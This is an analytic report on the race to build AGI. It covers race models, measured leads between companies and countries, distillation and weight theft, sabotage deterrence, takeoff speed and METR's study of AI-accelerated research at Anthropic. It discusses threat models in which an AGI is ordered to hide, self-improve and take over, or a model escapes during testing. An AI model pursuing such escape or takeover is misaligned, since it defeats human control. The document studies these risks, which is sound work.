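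Safety research can make a race more dangerous. In one example, enmity is 0.3, one state is ahead, and each deployment of the most powerful version carries some risk of disaster. If that risk is above about 20 percent, both states wait, and if the laggard catches up, they deploy only the weaker version. Below about 17 percent, both deploy the most powerful version immediately. With the other values in the example, a breakthrough that cuts the risk from 22 to 16 percent therefore raises the chance that the race ends in disaster from roughly 4 to roughly 17 percent. Further improvements do help, because by then both states are already deploying the most powerful version.

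A developer racing to build AGI first hopes to produce safety methods on the way and perhaps share them, but a method that removes only part of the danger may lead everyone to go ahead. This doesn't mean safety research is generally harmful. Stafford and colleagues point out that states that are very hostile to each other may already be willing to deploy their most dangerous systems, in which case making those systems safer reduces the risk.

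The GovAI model's other main result is that the race can become safer when the state behind catches up. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, a leader whose rival catches up has less room to invest in safety. In the GovAI model, a laggard will gamble on technology it barely understands if it has a decent chance of winning that way and strongly wants to avoid losing. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. A laggard with little chance of winning does not gamble, and neither does one that could accept defeat. Higher enmity never makes the race safer in this model.

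If this is right, a leader that pulls ahead to buy time for safety may provoke its rival into taking more risks. This conclusion is less solid than the arithmetic behind it. Where several outcomes are possible, Stafford and colleagues study the one with the lowest risk, so real states could face more risk. Their model also doesn't let states speed up by spending more, or drop out once they are too far behind. It covers states choosing whether to deploy a weapon, whereas a company training an AI model that might escape during testing would face some of the danger before it had decided to deploy anything.

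### How much of the haste comes from competition

Companies might hurry even without rivals, because they want revenue soon or because most of the harm from an unsafe system would fall on other people. Anyone who claims that competition shortens safety work has to separate its effect from the effects of these motives.

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) analyzes when two competing firms release their AI models. Each firm's model improves over time, quickly at first and then more slowly, and a better model does less harm. The first firm to release wins most of the market, 70 percent in the worked example. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Qi calls it preliminary and incomplete.

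In the example, the first release comes at time 0.38, in arbitrary units, when the AI has reached 32 percent of its possible quality. The best time for society would be 2.64, when the AI would have reached 93 percent. A firm without a competitor would wait until 2.40, so nearly all the haste comes from the fear of being second and very little from indifference to the harm.

Qi's claim that both firms release at 0.38 doesn't follow from these numbers. Two firms that released together would split the market and get about 0.15 each. A firm that let its rival release first and waited until 2.40 would get about 0.21, even with the smaller share. We should therefore expect one firm to rush and the other to wait, so the public would still get one rushed model, but not two.

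A bigger problem, at least for AGI, is that Qi's model assumes more development means less harm. Extra months make a product more reliable, but they can also make it more capable, and a misaligned system is more dangerous when it is more capable. The model is therefore more plausible for chatbots than for superintelligence. It is still useful for showing a risk of compulsory waiting periods. If firms have to freeze a system when they announce it, they will announce earlier and release something worse. The delay helps if they can keep working on the system during the wait.

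Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable during takeoff. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. In the main scenario, they race through takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If all three followed the common rule that was best for them as a group, takeoff would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4 percent.

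Gan then removes the two causes of haste one at a time. Removing the competition for a prize first would eliminate over 90 percent of the difference in risk. The share attributed to each cause depends on which is removed first, because each strengthens the other. Averaged over both orders, competition accounts for 65 percent of the difference, and the rest arises because companies count only their own share of the danger. Each company also races harder when there are more of them.

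Gan's scenario gives a reason to care more about time than about safety budgets, since a company with a large safety budget could still have too little time for safety research. The racing companies spend 5 percent of their computing power on safety. If a rule made them all spend 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to about 54 percent. Five times the computing power makes safety research only about 1.6 times as fast, because Gan assumes diminishing returns and assumes that half of the normal learning needs no dedicated computing power.

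These figures are limited evidence about real companies. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then sets the strength of competition so that companies choose to move that fast. The calculation shows how strong competition must be if companies know the danger is that great and hurry anyway, but they may think the danger is smaller. Below a risk of about 12 percent, impatience and disregard for other companies' losses would be enough to explain the pace without any competition. To tell whether competition explains a company's speed, one would need to know what its leaders believe about the risk.

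### What people and companies do

Experiments can show whether people behave like the players in these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports one by researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and elsewhere, in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. In such a game, as *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes it, a safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe choice by 1.5, so after ten rounds a company that always chose unsafe development would be at 15 and one that always chose safe development would be at 10. Each unsafe choice also adds to the risk that the winner suffers a setback. In the *Falling Behind* experiment, the maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent.

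People chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so and when they were behind, and less often when they were ahead. Their position in the race and their opponent's choices affected their behaviour more than their general attitude to risk did. This fits GovAI's picture of the frustrated laggard and gives some support to racers who say that a comfortable leader will be more careful. But these patterns come from exploratory analyses, so they need to be tested again. The setback in this game also affects only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe could affect everyone. The results are better evidence about impatience and imitation than about how a board of directors would treat a risk of extinction.

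In strategy games such as Intelligence Rising, people play the leaders of companies and governments. Players can negotiate, bluff and misunderstand one another, so the games can reveal ways for a race to go wrong that nobody has written into a mathematical model. But the organisers decide how quickly AI advances and how much players must give up for safety, and players risk nothing by losing. The share of games that end badly therefore doesn't show how likely a real race is to end badly.

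Company documents are better evidence of what developers expect. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's precautions may therefore depend on what others do, much as in *Racing to the Precipice*, though the clause doesn't show that OpenAI has made such an adjustment. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause if safety fell behind.

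Companies have also reportedly hurried releases. Qi recounts that Altman declared a "Code Red" in December 2025 after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important tests, and that OpenAI moved resources from planned products to speed up its response. Qi also cites industry sources who say companies released models "without a lot of holding time" and overruled employees who asked for delays. These second-hand reports don't establish which tests a company skipped or whether longer testing would have found anything. A company can also test faster because its tools have improved. To show that competition reduced safety, one would want to compare the hours and computing power spent on testing similar models before and after a rival caught up.

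Qi also takes recent release dates as confirmation of the model, which predicts that companies will release at about the same time. xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released major AI systems between 12 and 24 November 2025. But companies may release together for other reasons, such as receiving new chips at about the same time. And as we saw, Qi's own numbers favour one early release and one late one.

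The Future of Life Institute's safety index grades companies on their practices. It can show that one company does more than another under similar pressure, which suggests that managers have some choice. But every company in the index has competitors, so we can't use the grades to estimate how much safer any of them would be without a race. A company might also improve its grade by publishing more while spending less time on each model.

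Anthropic's decision to postpone its main training run while Google kept releasing AI models doesn't fit the simplest models of a race well. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader slows down for safety only if its lead is long enough to cover the delay. Anthropic may have thought its lead was long enough, wanted to set an example, or feared its own next model more than competition from Google.

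## How large a lead is, how long it lasts and what it could win

Time spent on safety work reduces a racer's lead, so the racer needs to know how large its lead is. The best public measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of seven points is about six months of progress at that rate.

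### Leads in 2026

Among American companies, the lead changes often. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the next longest stay, at a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

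A company's lead can last longer than any one model's, because the model that overtakes its best one may also be its own. It may also have a better model that it hasn't released. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei wrote on X that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

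Epoch AI estimates that China has trailed the United States by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. ChinaTalk would add about two months, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for a while, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Developers' own claims are less reliable. The Chinese company Moonshot said its Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models, but the American and British governments jointly assessed it as about six months behind in hacking ability, according to Chris McGuire in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

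For everyone else, the gap that matters is between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of four months in early 2026. Its list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives a lag of three months for October 2025 and six to seven months for hacking ability in October 2026. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so this gap partly measures the same thing as the gap between the two countries.

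### What a gap in months means

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, distinguishes backward-looking gaps from forward-looking ones. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was at the laggard's current level, and the forward-looking gap is how long the laggard will take to reach the leader's current level.

Epoch's scores show how the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps can differ. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier, so the backward-looking gap was at least five months. Three days after Kimi's release, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. At 14 points a year, a developer at Kimi's level would need between six and seven months to reach that score. A racer should care more about the forward-looking gap, because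 it is the time until the rival catches up, but it is harder to know because it depends on how fast the rival will improve.

Neither number is precise. Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which is about nine months of progress. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. Part of that difference may come from how the private tests are run, because testers often use outside providers for Chinese models, and those providers may run the models badly.

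### How rivals catch up

American companies have far more computing power than Chinese ones, so it's surprising that their lead in capabilities is so small. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank whose estimate ChinaTalk relies on, puts the leading American laboratories' advantage in computing power at about 16 to 1. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, this should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months.

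The think tank attributes the missing six and a half months to distillation, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) describes as prompting one model and training another on its answers. Companies often do this legitimately, for example to make smaller versions of their own models, but a developer can lose its lead when a competitor does it against the developer's wishes. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that Anthropic had caught three Chinese companies using over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million interactions. MiniMax was responsible for about 13 million of these and concentrated on getting the model to write software by itself. In September 2026 Anthropic reported a campaign by Alibaba with 151 million exchanges, more than nine times the earlier three companies' total.

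The 13-month lead, and therefore the share that distillation explains, depends heavily on the estimate of computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from an advantage of 10 to 1, and AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* from 5 to 1. At a little over three months per doubling, those ratios would give leads of about 11 months and 7.5 months. The 7.5-month lead is close to the gap Epoch measures, so distillation would explain almost nothing. The three ratios don't measure quite the same thing, and the truth probably lies between the extremes. War on the Rocks also considers it complex to work out how much of China's progress comes from distillation alone.

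ChinaTalk prefers to call the whole process "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another. A lab a few months behind can copy efficiency gains that others paid to discover, and buy training data and practice environments for perhaps a tenth of their original price. It can also read research blogs, hear about ideas at parties in San Francisco, or receive secrets from spies. American companies draft behind one another in many of the same ways, and can also hire each other's staff.

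Leading companies are trying to make distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic has early evidence that its measures cut the data lost to distillers by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Hiding the reasoning works best when the reasoning is what a competitor wants, as with a mathematical problem. When a model writes software, the customer has to see the code and the steps the model takes, and a competitor can run tests to find the code that works and train on it. This is a problem for a company racing to build AGI first, because models that write software well are also the kind that speed up AI research.

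Access to chips also affects how long a lead lasts. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that export controls make computing power about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies. The controls don't block all access, however. According to McGuire, the White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. Anthropic's paper *2028* argues that the United States and its allies could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if they stopped both distillation and evasion of the export controls. The lower end of that range is close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 13 to 14 months if China could no longer follow the United States. The upper end would require something more, such as a widening gap in chips. Anthropic would gain commercially from both policies, which is a reason to check its numbers but not to dismiss them.

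China has advantages of its own, but Qian doubts that they would let it overtake the United States. China generates about twice as much electricity, yet it lacks the advanced chips to turn more of that power into AI. Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at one in 2025. Following a leader also helps a country that is behind only while there is a leader to follow. Partly for this reason, Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests. He especially doubts that China would go on to push the frontier far by itself.

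### Stolen weights

Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can give a perfect copy overnight, while distillation takes months and gives an imperfect one. Somebody who has the weights can run the model, retrain it and remove its safety training.

The research organisation RAND describes five levels of protection in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. At each level, a developer can probably stop most attacks of the following kind:

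1. Attempts by amateurs.
2. Opportunistic attacks by professionals who make only a moderate effort.
3. Attacks by criminal gangs and by insiders.
4. Standard operations by the most capable state hacking organisations.
5. The same organisations' top-priority operations.

A company that believes it is building the most important weapon in history should expect the fifth kind of attack. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections for its most capable models in 2025, its rules did not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, so it was aiming below level 4 on RAND's scale. UA.News reports that Anthropic has since done more, including training sensitive models on isolated computing clusters and fixing over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. These measures don't show which level Anthropic has reached, and finding that many vulnerabilities may mean that the company searched thoroughly,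 that it had a great many, or both.

Stealing a model's weights doesn't give a thief the chips to run millions of copies, or the leader's next model. A country with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power could run about a sixteenth as many copies of the same system. Theft therefore matters most if a few copies are enough to do harm, and less if the contest depends on how much research each side's AI systems can do.

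### Would takeoff make a small lead large?

Racers reasonably argue that, despite these small numbers, a short lead could grow large once AI speeds up research. If a leader is three months ahead at the ordinary pace and its AI then speeds up its research tenfold, it will make 30 months of ordinary progress in the next three months. By then, its rival will have reached only the point where the leader began to speed up.

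The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the assumptions that the rival does not speed up and the leader does not slow down. The table shows what happens to a three-month lead during three calendar months if either assumption fails. All figures are in months of ordinary progress.

| What happens | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader moves at 10×, rival at the ordinary pace | 30 | 3 | 30 |
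| Leader moves at 10×, rival at 5× | 30 | 15 | 18 |
| Both move at 10× | 30 | 30 | 3 |
| Leader stops for two months, then moves at 10×; rival at the ordinary pace | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Leader stops for two months, then moves at 10×; rival at 5× | 10 | 15 | −2 |

In the last row, a careful leader ends up behind a rival that is only half as fast. These speeds are invented, and they are much higher than the evidence so far supports. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. At twice the ordinary speed, the lead in the first row would grow from three months to six.

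Whether the rival speeds up depends partly on the leader. If the leader sells access to its best model, competitors can use it for their own research. Keeping the model private would prevent this and deny others new outputs to train their models on, but the leader would give up revenue it needs to buy chips. The leader's advantage in computing power also matters, because AIs that do research need computers to run on and to experiment with. This advantage helps the United States against China more than it helps one American company against another. If two companies have similar numbers of chips and their models are three months apart, the second should speed up perhaps three months after the first.

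The other assumption is harder to meet for someone who races in order to be safe. Amodei recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to improve the next one. At ten times the ordinary speed, 90 days would bring about 30 months of ordinary progress. A company that waited that long alone would lose the whole advantage in the racers' example. He wants a law to make everyone wait. Anthropic has begun with 14 days, which at that speed would equal less than five months of ordinary progress.

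Even in the first row, the lead grows in technological progress but not in calendar time. After three months the rival reaches the level at which the leader sped up. If it then speeds up as well, it will stay three calendar months behind. The leader's technology is 30 months ahead at the ordinary pace of progress, but the leader still has only three months to use any particular advantage before the rival has it too.

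### What a winner could do with the lead

A three-month lead would be plenty if AGI gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a technological superiority large enough to prevail over all rivals. Bostrom, whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, defines it as an advantage that would enable its holder to achieve "complete world domination".

The argument that a lead matters is that AGI could do most or all human work, and that large groups of AGI systems could speed up economic growth and invention and help governments make decisions. A country with a far stronger economy and better technology could then build a far stronger military. In early 2025, Amodei described such systems to ChinaTalk as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", equivalent to 10 million people who could each win a Nobel Prize in any field. He expected them to help with science and the economy, as well as with intelligence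 work and controlling drone swarms.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts seem strongest at the step from better technology to military superiority, because that step takes time. Once a weapon is designed, somebody still has to build factories, obtain materials, test the weapon and train forces to use it. AI may accelerate this work too, but there's no reason to expect it to speed up construction as much as programming. Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho of Epoch AI similarly complain that predictions of futuristic technology often rest only on AI getting more capable, without serious analysis of how hard the technology is to build.

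Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions how a marginal advantage in a frontier model would become military domination. Manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics have always mattered in wars, and he sees no reason to treat them as secondary now. He still agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply halt while China continues.

A racer could reply that the decisive step may not need factories. An AI that can break into nearly every computer could disable an opponent's communications and weapons in days. Someone who expects a lead of a few months to be decisive should expect it to work mainly through software. But the attack would also have to disable the opponent's nuclear forces, including those with few connections to outside networks, and the attacker would have to be nearly certain that it had worked. If even one missile submarine can still fire, the attacker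 may not dare to use its advantage.

The answer to this dispute affects whether AGI development is a race in the ordinary sense. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a race has a finish line and that "there is no GDP race". If AGI brings a decisive advantage, whoever comes second may lose for good. If it brings only a large but temporary benefit, the others can act together against the leader while they catch up, so being six months late would be a serious setback but rarely a permanent one.

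A short lead can be useful even if it doesn't let the leader dominate. Before releasing Mythos publicly, Anthropic let partner organisations use the model to find and fix faults in their software. According to Epoch AI, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that AI found many of them. A lead used this way gives defenders a few months to prepare before attackers get the same abilities.

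### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of preventive attack, which worries Katzke and Futerman, can be a source of stability. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under this arrangement, no state tries to gain dominance through AI because each expects its rivals to sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and, if these fail, by bombing its data centres.

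Sabotage has an advantage over nuclear retaliation as a deterrent because it doesn't have to destroy much. If the leader is six months ahead, an attack that delays it by six months removes the lead.

But deterrence requires that each side can tell when the other has gone too far. A nuclear missile launch is obvious, but an AI project can go from a helpful research assistant to near-superintelligence in the same buildings, using the same amount of electricity. Waiting for proof may mean acting too late, but a state that acts on suspicion may start a war over an ordinary product. The attacker also has to hit enough targets. Several American companies are within a few months of one another, so crippling one would change little unless the others stopped too.

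Deterrence also conflicts with the advice to protect model weights. Isolated computers and strict secrecy keep out saboteurs and foreign observers as well as thieves. If a racer reached RAND's fifth security level, its rivals would know less about its progress and have fewer mild ways to interfere, so they might go straight to missiles. For deterrence to remain stable, a racer would have to leave its project somewhat visible and vulnerable, which few governments would accept for what they regard as their most important technology.

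Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who would combine deterrence with cooperation, say a preventive war is especially plausible if a country can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. This suggests using deterrence to support an agreement with inspections. Without such an agreement, deterrent threats give each side a reason to speed up its work and hide it.

### After alignment is solved

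Suppose the racer wins, nobody attacks it, and its AGI reliably does what it is told. Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, argues that this may only postpone the disaster:

1. The first AGIs will probably follow their owners' orders, since people who run AGI projects like power and this kind of alignment looks easier than giving an AI good values of its own.
2. To stop others from building AGI, the winner would have to take drastic action, such as sabotaging every rival project and then monitoring the world for new ones. If takeoff is fairly slow, that is risky and could lead to nuclear war, so the winner may not do it.
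3. AGI then spreads to more and more owners, and their systems become able to improve themselves.
4. Sooner or later, one owner orders an AGI to hide, improve itself and take over. Whoever attacks first probably wins.

Herd fears that the first attacker would tend to be the worst of the AGI owners, because decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction. Alignment doesn't prevent this, since each AGI does exactly what its owner wants.

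The risk of an attack rises with the number of owners. Suppose each owner independently has a 1 percent chance per year of ordering one, a figure made up for illustration. With nine owners, the number of states that have nuclear weapons, the chance that at least one orders an attack within a year is about 9 percent. With a hundred, it is about 63 percent. Herd mentions the nuclear-armed states as a partly encouraging precedent, and he thinks humanity could survive with a handful of superintelligences under different governments, though not indefinitely.

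A commenter on the essay objected that if a first strike with AGI is likely to succeed, the original winner could have used the same abilities to stop AGI from spreading. If preventing the spread is too difficult, the commenter argued, a later attacker shouldn't be able to take over and stay in power either. Herd replied that an action can succeed and still be bloody, so responsible people put it off until someone less responsible acts. This answers the objection, but it makes the argument depend more on the character of the people who have AGI than on the technology. Herd also came to think that the first owners would see the danger and probably try to stop the spread, even at considerable risk.

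The measured leads make the third step more plausible. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, anyone with enough computers could run a system as capable as the first AGI within a year, unless developers stop publishing weights or governments stop them. The winner would have a better system by then and could use it for defence, but better AI doesn't always protect people in time. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The defenders had already fixed the faults, but an attacker with a model months behind the best could still have reached users first.

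Herd hopes that the first people to control AGI will declare a worldwide moratorium on building more, enforce it with as little violence as possible and share the benefits widely enough for other governments to accept the moratorium. A racer that agrees with him would also have to plan how to get its rivals' consent, or the power to impose the moratorium without it, within the few months before they have AGI too.

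## How much time takeoff would leave

A racer who leaves the decisive safety work until takeoff can finish it only if takeoff lasts long enough. That depends on how much AI speeds up AI research and on whether each speedup leads to a bigger one.

### The feedback loop

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems write code, run experiments and suggest ideas that make the next models more capable or cheaper to run. This loop speeds up progress somewhat, but progress doesn't have to keep accelerating. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so each improvement takes more work than the last. If the difficulty grows faster than the AI workforce, progress jumps when AI takes over the research and then slows down again.

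Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, reduce the matter to one number in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine that AI does all AI research and that the stock of chips stays fixed. Their number, *r*, is how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Software efficiency here means how much useful AI work a developer gets out of a chip. Progress keeps speeding up if *r* is above 1, holds steady at 1 and fades below 1, for the following reason:

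1. To double efficiency once more, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). That factor is 1.4 if *r* is 2, and 4 if *r* is 0.5.
2. Each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before.

The table assumes, purely for illustration, that the first doubling takes four months.

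| *r* | Months for each of the first five doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4, 5.4, 7.2, 9.8, 13.1 | 39.5 |
| 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 4, 3.6, 3.2, 2.8, 2.5 | 16 |
| 2 | 4, 2.8, 2, 1.4, 1 | 11 |

In a later Forethought paper, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden put *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a best guess of 1.2. They guess there is a 60 percent chance that the loop would pack more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20 percent chance that it would pack in more than ten years.

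Their range for *r* includes values both below and above 1, so their evidence is consistent with a takeoff that fizzles out. At their best guess, the acceleration is fairly gentle, with each doubling taking about 11 percent less time than the last. The time a takeoff would leave then depends heavily on how much research speeds up when AI first takes it over, and on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits.

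### Chips and experiments

An idea for improving AI is of little use until someone tests it, and tests need computing power. A company could have a million brilliant AIs doing research but too few chips to test their ideas. The AIs also run on chips, which leaves fewer for experiments.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In this formula, the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes human and AI researchers, and compute is the computing power available for research. If AI makes labour ten times as productive and compute stays the same, progress speeds up only about 3.5 times. With compute fixed, doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times as much labour, and quadrupling it takes about twelve times as much.

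The formula probably overestimates the effect of very large increases in labour. It implies that a thousandfold increase would speed up progress 45 times with no extra chips, which is hard to believe if researchers already have more ideas than they can test.

The same kind of limit applies within a project. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, described by Tom's Hardware, each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and by April 2026 the unreleased Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. But if such work takes up a fifth of a research project, an AI that did it instantly would still leave four fifths of the project to do.

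### METR's findings at Anthropic

The most thorough outside study of the loop so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks on it, interviewed about 15 employees, and saw test scores for unreleased models, as well as figures on computing power and staff.

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks nearly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

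METR's overall uncertainty is wider than that interval. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

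The index may also be misleading. It measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may improve faster on those than on messy real work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look fast by comparison. But the index could understate future progress if AI takes over more of the research.

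A short burst of progress is even weaker evidence, because one unusually good model can make a trend look much steeper than it is. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* analyses the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview and finds a pace of more than four times normal. The jump would be equivalent to an increase from 12 to 87 hours of skilled human work in the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's figure for the whole year is less than half that pace.

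### How much of the speedup comes from AI

A company could double its pace by buying more chips or hiring more people. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current speedup, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

Tadepalli thinks AI's share is below 50 percent, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. This experimental compute is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out as an explanation. Under his formula, doubling both labour and research compute doubles progress, with compute contributing 45 percent of the gain.

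The two estimates lead to different expectations about takeoff. The speedup can grow as fast as models improve if most of it comes from AI's own work. But if half comes from extra chips, it can grow only as fast as companies buy chips or take them away from customers, and chip factories and power plants take years to build. AI's role still matters under Tadepalli's argument, because the extra chips would have been less useful without AI to use them.

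METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but finds it hard to say by how much. METR's own staff did not fully agree either, according to NDTV.

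### Was it already twice as fast in September?

METR's finding seems to conflict with what Anthropic had published shortly before. In August the company said that AI had made its research much faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report released with the model in September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling and estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. The figure in a later card, for Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 times.

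METR's 1.9 is higher than the Haiku card's 1.7 at least partly because METR included newer models that Anthropic had trained but not released. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October. Anyone who looked only at released models would have seen the acceleration later.

The August figure was also closer to two than it sounded. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that, in the private version of its August report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true speedup was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might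 already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

A high score alone does not meet that threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy defines a doubling as two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration. Making each researcher twice as productive would not be enough, because doubling labour less than doubles progress.

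On 10 November, Anthropic said in a document for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, in the system card for its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, it had said with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the card concerned a single model, while the listing document concerned the direction of the company's research.

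Relying on expectations is sensible, because by the time tests show that progress has sped up, the research behind it is months old. But the public then has to trust a forecast without seeing the evidence for it. The listing document doesn't say which models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

### What the companies say about themselves

Much of the other evidence comes from the developers and has had no outside audit. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is the share of its AI research work that Claude leads under human supervision. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that this share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, based on ratings by its own models. Leading work is also different from doing it without help, and success with the easiest quarter of the work may be a poor guide to success with the hardest.

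Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to. It adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the amount of code and not its quality.

Employees' estimates are higher still. In informal polls in October, staff using Anthropic's best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. If that were true of all research labour, Tadepalli's formula would give nearly four times the ordinary pace even without extra chips. METR found only about half that. Delay could explain some of the difference, since the polls were about a new model and METR's figure covers a whole year. But METR considered the polls very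 weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and faster employees don't necessarily make a company faster.

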